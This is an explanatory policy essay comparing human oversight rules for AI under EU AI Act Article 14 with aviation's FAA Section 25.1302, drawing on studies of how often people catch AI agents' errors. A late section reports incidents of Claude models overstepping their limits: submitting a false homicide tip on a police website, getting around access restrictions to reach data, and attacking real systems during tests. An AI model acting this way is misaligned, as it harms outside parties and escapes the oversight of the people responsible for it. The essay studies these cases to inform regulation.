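The first standard to appear covers quality management, the procedures a provider uses to control how it develops, documents and maintains AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The standard supports compliance with Article 17, on quality management, but does not explain how to meet Article 14.

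The human oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, is less advanced. The German standards institute published the draft on 7 August 2026 as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and DIN took comments until 7 October. The draft divides oversight measures into three categories:

- Retrospective review, in which a person examines the system's output afterwards. A recruiter might check last week's rejections.
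- Alert-triggered intervention, in which a person steps in after a warning, for example that the system has started to reject far more applicants than usual.
- Continuous monitoring, in which a person watches the system as it works.

The draft also covers several matters that Article 14 leaves open. It has clauses on the time a person has to react, on systems for which real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and on overseers who have too much to do. Another clause limits the remaining risk when a provider leaves an oversight measure to the deployer. One clause covers testing for automation bias, and a separate one covers making overseers aware of it. The draft also sets separate requirements for disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and bringing the system to a safe state.

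A draft standard creates no presumption of conformity. The committee must first address the comments, CEN and CENELEC must publish the final text, and the Commission must then check it against the act before listing it. The European trade union confederation ETUC (2025) reported that in October 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC allowed the committee's draft standards to skip the final formal vote if the vote at the public comment stage was positive.

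Until the standard is ready, providers have to rely on the text of Article 14 and on non-binding advice. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published a practical guide to the article in December 2025.

### How Article 14 compares with Section 25.1302

Both rules concern equipment that people supervise. They specify what those people must be able to do but don't prescribe a particular design. Their procedures for showing compliance are very different.

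An airplane manufacturer must convince the FAA before it gets approval. Under Article 16 of the AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the provider must ensure that its own system complies. For most uses in Annex III, including hiring, the provider also does the assessment itself. Of the Annex III uses, only biometric systems may need assessment by an independent body.

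AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment that the law covering that product requires. The assessment can involve an independent body, but some product laws let manufacturers rely on harmonised standards instead.

National authorities supervise most systems once they are on the market. The Commission's AI Office supervises many of the systems built on a general-purpose AI model if the same company or group developed both the model and the system.

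| | Section 25.1302 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 2 July 2013 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Who must show compliance | The company seeking approval for a design or a design change | The provider of the AI system |
| To whom | The FAA, or a designee if the FAA delegates the finding, before approval | For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses itself before sale and authorities can check later. Some biometric systems and products need an independent assessment |
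| By what evidence | Similarity to an approved system, design description, analysis, evaluation or test | Technical documentation showing that the system meets the requirements. Following a listed harmonised standard creates a presumption that it does |
| Must users be trained? | The rule assumes trained pilots, and other rules govern their training | Article 14 does not require it, but Article 26 requires deployers to choose trained overseers |
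| Designs already in use | Airlines need not modify existing airplanes, and changed designs can sometimes keep older rules | Exempt until the design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 |

Small companies, and somewhat larger ones that the act calls small mid-caps, may use a simplified form for the technical documentation. Using it does not reduce the oversight requirements.

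### EASA's proposals for AI in aviation

Article 14 will not apply directly to AI in an airliner's cockpit. The AI Act lets aviation and some other sectors keep their own safety laws and approval procedures, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to their products. The European Parliament and Council added machinery to these sectors in 2026. An airline that used AI to screen job applicants would still have to follow the ordinary rules for hiring systems.

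The AI Act instead affects aviation through the EU's basic aviation law. When the Commission adopts detailed aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components, it must take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The 2026 amendments extended this duty to more parts of the aviation law, with immediate effect. Because the duty binds the Commission, an avionics company faces no new oversight requirement until the aviation rules change.

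EASA has begun to draft those changes. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, with specifications for "AI trustworthiness", according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. The comment period was three months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

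EASA has listed all related certification specifications among the documents it intends to amend. These could include CS-25, which contains the European version of Section 25.1302.

EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. Level 1 systems assist a person, for example by suggesting an airport to divert to. In Level 2, which EASA calls human-AI teaming, the system also makes some decisions or takes some actions under human supervision. The first proposal covers these two levels and includes guidance on human factors, ethics and ways to gain assurance that an AI system works as intended.

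EASA's earlier concept papers divide teaming into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the AI system helps a person reach their goal, under a division of tasks agreed in advance, and reports what it has done. In collaboration, the person and the system work toward a shared goal and can reassign tasks as the situation changes. Both then need the same picture of what is happening, so communication is essential. An AI system that managed a descent within limits set by the pilots would be cooperating. If it could also propose a new plan after an unexpected tailwind and agree with the pilots on who would carry out each part, that would be closer to collaboration.

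Like the AI Act, EASA's work addresses automation bias. In slides from November 2025, EASA moved the topic of over-reliance on AI from a group of ethics objectives to its material on human factors.

EASA's work on Level 3, advanced automation, is at an earlier stage. A proposed third issue of its concept paper covers operations where the human user is "either remotely present, or not present."

### Oversight duties in the United States

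US oversight duties that refer specifically to AI mostly apply to particular users or decisions.

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum to federal agencies, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It sets rules for their own use of "high-impact" AI, which covers systems that are a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must provide suitable human oversight, train the people who operate these systems and, where practicable, make sure there is a fail-safe. They can waive these practices in some circumstances. The memorandum does not regulate private companies that use AI.

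Some states have gone further for particular decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in effect since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified health professional must make that decision.

California's privacy regulations, completed in September 2025, give businesses a reason to involve people in significant decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, but do not require it. From 1 January 2027, the regulations impose duties on businesses that use automated technology in place of human judgment for these decisions. A business can avoid those duties if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The conditions on knowledge and authority resemble parts of Article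 14, but human involvement does not exempt a business from its duties under EU law.

The newest federal commitments are voluntary. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These commitments concern how the companies supervise themselves and do not require that a recruiter, doctor or pilot using an AI system be able to understand its output or stop it.

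## How far does the aviation experience apply to AI oversight?

Aviation is a better guide to how people supervise machines than to how governments should regulate that supervision. In recent experiments, people missed errors by AI systems much as pilots missed mode changes, and were often confident in their work. The regulatory lessons are harder to apply because pilots are licensed and supervise a fixed design, whereas the people who oversee AI range from engineers to supermarket recruiters, and the systems they oversee keep changing. Of the lessons regulators might take from the FAA's experience, the one about near misses applies best to AI.

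### Who makes the comparison

Keeping a "human in the loop" is quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, as Spatola observed in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026). About a decade earlier, the legal scholar Jones urged policymakers in *The Ironies of Automation Law* (2015) to treat people and machines as interdependent, as system engineers had done thirty years before that.

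Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) draw on aviation more directly in *Humans in the Loop*. They describe the "MABA-MABA trap," named after "men are better at" and "machines are better at." A policymaker falls into it by noticing that machines are good at repetitive work and people are good at judging context, then adding a person to the machine and expecting the best of both. Crootof and colleagues argue that the combination has faults of its own, such as clumsy handovers. One example is the 737 MAX, for which Boeing gave pilots neither an effective interface with MCAS nor simulator training on it. Another is Tesla's Autopilot, which in 16 known cases switched itself off less than a second before a crash.

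They think regulators can do better, and they take as models American rules for railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices. For example, designers of systems that stop trains automatically must keep the operator "in the loop" for at least 30 minutes at a time and give timely feedback on what the system is doing and why. In 2013 the FAA refused the pilots' union's request for a general requirement that pilots be actively involved, so the FAA and the railroad regulator, which belong to the same department, have taken different views of what a supervisor needs.

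Crootof and colleagues also see limits to these models. Expert agencies wrote the rules for industries where failures kill people, and such expensive regulation may be harder to justify elsewhere. A regulator can count train crashes, but it is much less clear how to measure whether a recruiter's oversight has protected applicants from discrimination.

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, is more skeptical of human oversight itself. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that oversight can then make a bad algorithm look acceptable. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. By that standard, Section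 25.1302 is an incomplete model, because it requires a manufacturer to support pilots in their supervisory role but not to justify giving them that role.

### How often people catch an AI system's errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an AI agent's work only appears to be finished. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by itself. Thirty-six people who knew basic Python each did six programming tasks with a coding agent, and an automatic check reported whether the agent's code passed.

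The code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it was wrong and failed the check, and a comment pointed out the fault. In the last two, it was wrong but passed because the check did not cover the requirement or unusual case that the agent had got wrong. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a usable result, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 tasks they failed, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They easily noticed the faults that the check exposed.

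A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

Most of the airline pilots in Johnson and Pritchett's experiment also failed to catch an error in time. Their failure rate isn't comparable to the programmers', because the pilots were descending toward a runway and the programmers had no time limit. But in both cases, people needed to look beyond accurate information to find the error. The display named the mode correctly, and the code had passed the check.

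Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the record of an agent's steps. With a wordy existing display, participants missed small errors that had important effects. The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Boeing was similarly disappointed by the green box it drew around new modes.

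Results from real laboratory work are harder to interpret. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The person detected 12 percent of the errors made by one group of agents in each of the first two experiments, and 26 percent in the third. Other agents may have caught many of the rest first, so these figures do not measure how many errors the person would have missed when working alone.

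The person also noticed different things from the agents, who often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. In one case the person saw that the measurements had shifted from one type of structure toward another, and two agents then found a bias in how the team was collecting data. This is a reason to keep people involved even when their catch rate is low.

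*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most of the controlled evidence comes from artificial checking tasks, and that researchers know much less about oversight at work. Companies still depend on human oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74 percent of which relied primarily on human evaluation.

### Different overseers and different machines

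An airline pilot has a license and training on the particular airplane, and usually flies with another pilot. The AI Act requires deployers to choose competent and trained overseers, but a recruiter needs no license to supervise a hiring system.

In the Python experiment, self-described beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If skill in the underlying task helps this much, pilots are close to a best case for human oversight, and their trouble with modes should make regulators more worried about less qualified overseers.

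Other overseers do have the advantage of time. The crew at Schiphol had about 100 seconds between the autothrottle's change of mode and the stall warning, while a recruiter could take a day over a doubtful rejection. In practice, the recruiter may not have a day to spare. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

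The difference between the machines is a bigger problem for the comparison. An airliner has a finite set of modes, and a manual can explain when it switches from one to another. The best crews in the 2013 study could therefore avoid confusion by working out in advance what the airplane would do.

AI agents are much harder to anticipate than cockpit automation. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), nobody can list every sequence of an agent's actions in advance, because developers build agents to handle many situations without step-by-step instructions. The paper adds that thorough testing costs too much for most deployers and that reviewing only the output does not reliably catch errors, so it concludes that people must supervise agents while they work.

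If that is right, an AI agent may not be able to meet Section 25.1302's standard that equipment behave predictably, and overseers may lose the method that worked best for pilots. A designer could still make the agent's limits predictable, for example by specifying which actions always need a person's approval. The problem is smaller for a system that only ranks job applicants, because it does one thing and doesn't have to change between updates.

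### Does a duty need an agreed test?

Section 25.1302, the 2013 design rule, has no pass mark, and nobody assessed MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, against it. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems partly because technical standards were late. One could conclude that an oversight requirement without an agreed test is either delayed or met only with paperwork.

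The FAA's record supports only part of this, because the longest delay came after the rule was drafted and the agency adopted it without a complete test. If a regulator waits for such a test before adopting a rule, it may never get the experience it needs to write the test.

The danger that oversight becomes mere paperwork is greater with AI because most providers of systems for sensitive uses will assess themselves. Green found that policies often call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it, so a company could choose whatever measure makes its overseers look good. The results of Dissanayake and colleagues show that some of the obvious measures would be misleading.

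| Measure in tasks with a silent fault | When the person fixed the fault | When the person missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the final code, first round (out of 5) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence in the final code, second round (out of 5) | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Self-rated thoroughness (out of 5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time spent not typing | 62 percent | 43 percent |

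Confidence barely differed between the people who caught the fault and those who missed it. A log of keystrokes could mislead, since those who caught the fault spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Time on the task distinguished the two groups better, but a company could easily meet a minimum time by making people wait. Green also rejects the override rate, the share of outputs that overseers change, because a person can override a correct output as well as a wrong one.

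A more direct method is to plant known errors and count how many of them people catch, as both this experiment and Johnson and Pritchett's did. But participants caught 8 percent of the faults in one programming task and 75 percent in another, so whoever chooses the errors largely determines the score. That is a reason to have an independent body choose them, and to distrust a single pass mark across hiring, medicine and policing.

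American medical device rules offer a compromise, with a binding requirement to test and separate guidance on how to do it. According to Crootof and colleagues, manufacturers of certain devices must test them to confirm that the design and labeling are "sufficient for effective use by the intended user." Article 14 of the AI Act has no comparable requirement to test oversight with real overseers, though the draft European standard covers testing for automation bias.

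### Should regulators hire specialists first?

When the FAA issued Section 25.1302, it had too few human factors specialists to meet demand, and a new AI authority would do well to avoid the same shortage. The nuclear regulator's guidelines on control rooms and other interfaces run to 563 pages, according to Crootof and colleagues, and they would be of little use to an agency whose staff could not apply them.

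The authority would also need specialists in human factors and experimental psychology. An engineer may know how a hiring model fails but not how to test whether recruiters notice the failures. Such a test requires planting realistic errors, recruiting typical users and interpreting their mistakes, which are skills from those two fields.

However, agencies rarely get money to hire people for a rule that does not yet exist. If the FAA had waited until it was fully staffed, Section 25.1302 might have come even later. The EU instead set the dates for its AI rules first, then postponed them, partly because national authorities were not ready.

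So requiring the specialists to be in place first seems too strict. It would be more realistic for the law that sets the starting date to also fund the staff. For most AI systems, the need for these specialists is also less immediate than it was at the FAA, because a provider that assesses its own system does not have to wait for an official's approval. The provider still needs its own expertise, however, and a small software company may have none.

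### What happens to products already in use?

Even if the FAA had issued Section 25.1302 soon after its 1996 findings, the rule would not have covered the airplanes that crashed at Schiphol and San Francisco. The AI Act similarly exempts most systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. The aviation evidence suggests that such a rule leaves most of the existing risk in place for years.

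An exemption for old systems may matter less for AI because software has a much shorter life than an airliner. A hiring system from 2027 could be obsolete by 2030, while airlines fly some jets for decades. If companies replace their systems every few years, the exemption will soon apply to few of them.

Whether an AI system keeps its exemption depends on what counts as a significant change. A company could improve the model inside a product step by step, keep the product's name and documentation the same, and argue that no single step was significant. Boeing won exceptions for the 737 MAX with a similar argument. There is no evidence yet of how AI companies will use the exemption, since the duties have not begun.

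The case for exempting existing products from new rules is also weaker for AI. Refitting thousands of cockpits would be extremely expensive, and pilots would have to unlearn old habits. An AI provider, however, can often update its software for every customer at once. Customers would still have to retrain their staff, but that justifies a transition period of a year or two rather than an open-ended exemption.

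### Near misses as evidence

The Moscow incident before the Nagoya crash and the false height readings that Boeing studied before the Schiphol crash were both timely warnings, but the authorities did not require a fix that would have protected either airplane.

AI companies now have near misses too. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, so nobody forwarded it to the police.

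Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the event, which the police had known nothing about. The spam label, rather than anyone supervising the model, prevented harm.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action. In another kind, Claude got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal impact. An official who counted only harm would therefore learn very little from them, even though they show that a model can act on outside websites for weeks before anyone notices.

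Such reports should be read with care because the number of incidents found depends heavily on how hard someone looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained access to other organizations' systems. It found a fourth in August while preparing records for METR, an independent evaluator, then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. If regulators punish companies according to the number of incidents they report, the companies that search most carefully will look the most dangerous.

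Test conditions can also exaggerate the risk. In the four cybersecurity cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude did have access, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But when its researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them.

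These objections apply more to counting near misses than to studying them. One well-described event at Moscow was enough to show that a pilot and an autopilot could work against each other. Boeing's statistics on the altimeter fault, by contrast, were reassuring but incomplete.

Aviation has the advantage that pilots can report to NASA, which does not regulate them, while an AI company decides for itself which records to search and, often, what to publish. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute praises aviation companies for being open about their mistakes and for investing in testing without being told to. That praise is somewhat generous, because some airlines have refused to share pilots' reports for fear of lawsuits. An AI reporting system would need similar independence and better legal protection for those who report.

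### Can rulemaking keep up?

The FAA took 27 months to turn its proposal for Section 25.1302 into a final rule, and that was one of the shorter stages. AI changed a great deal in less time. METR measures how long a task AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the hours a skilled human would need. This figure was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours for the best public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

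The comparison is inexact because the tasks changed, and it has other problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time was more reliable than the task length itself. METR (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Even at that older rate, the task length would grow about fourteenfold during the FAA's 27 months.

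A longer task also gives an overseer more to check. A reviewer can perhaps repeat the important parts of an hour's work, but few people will do that for 27 hours' work. Oversight that suited the systems of 2025 may be unworkable for those on sale when a rule takes effect.

Regulating AI faster would risk writing the wrong test into law, a problem aviation has also had. The 1977 alerting rule, which prescribed colors for warning lights, stayed unchanged until 2010 even though cockpit equipment had outgrown it. Designers could comply with the old autopilot rule whether or not pilots understood the mode display. A hurried AI law that required a high override rate, a minimum number of clicks or a confident overseer could do the same kind of damage, and companies would design their products around it.

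People change much more slowly than AI. Their tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works was a problem for airlines in the 1990s and appeared again among Python programmers in 2026. A law that requires providers to show that typical overseers can catch serious errors should therefore last longer than one that specifies a screen layout or a type of model. The method for showing this can go in a technical standard, which is easier to revise than a law. The EU intends to do this for Article 14. But someone still has to revise the standard, and the FAA left its own guidance on autopilots in place for more than thirty years.
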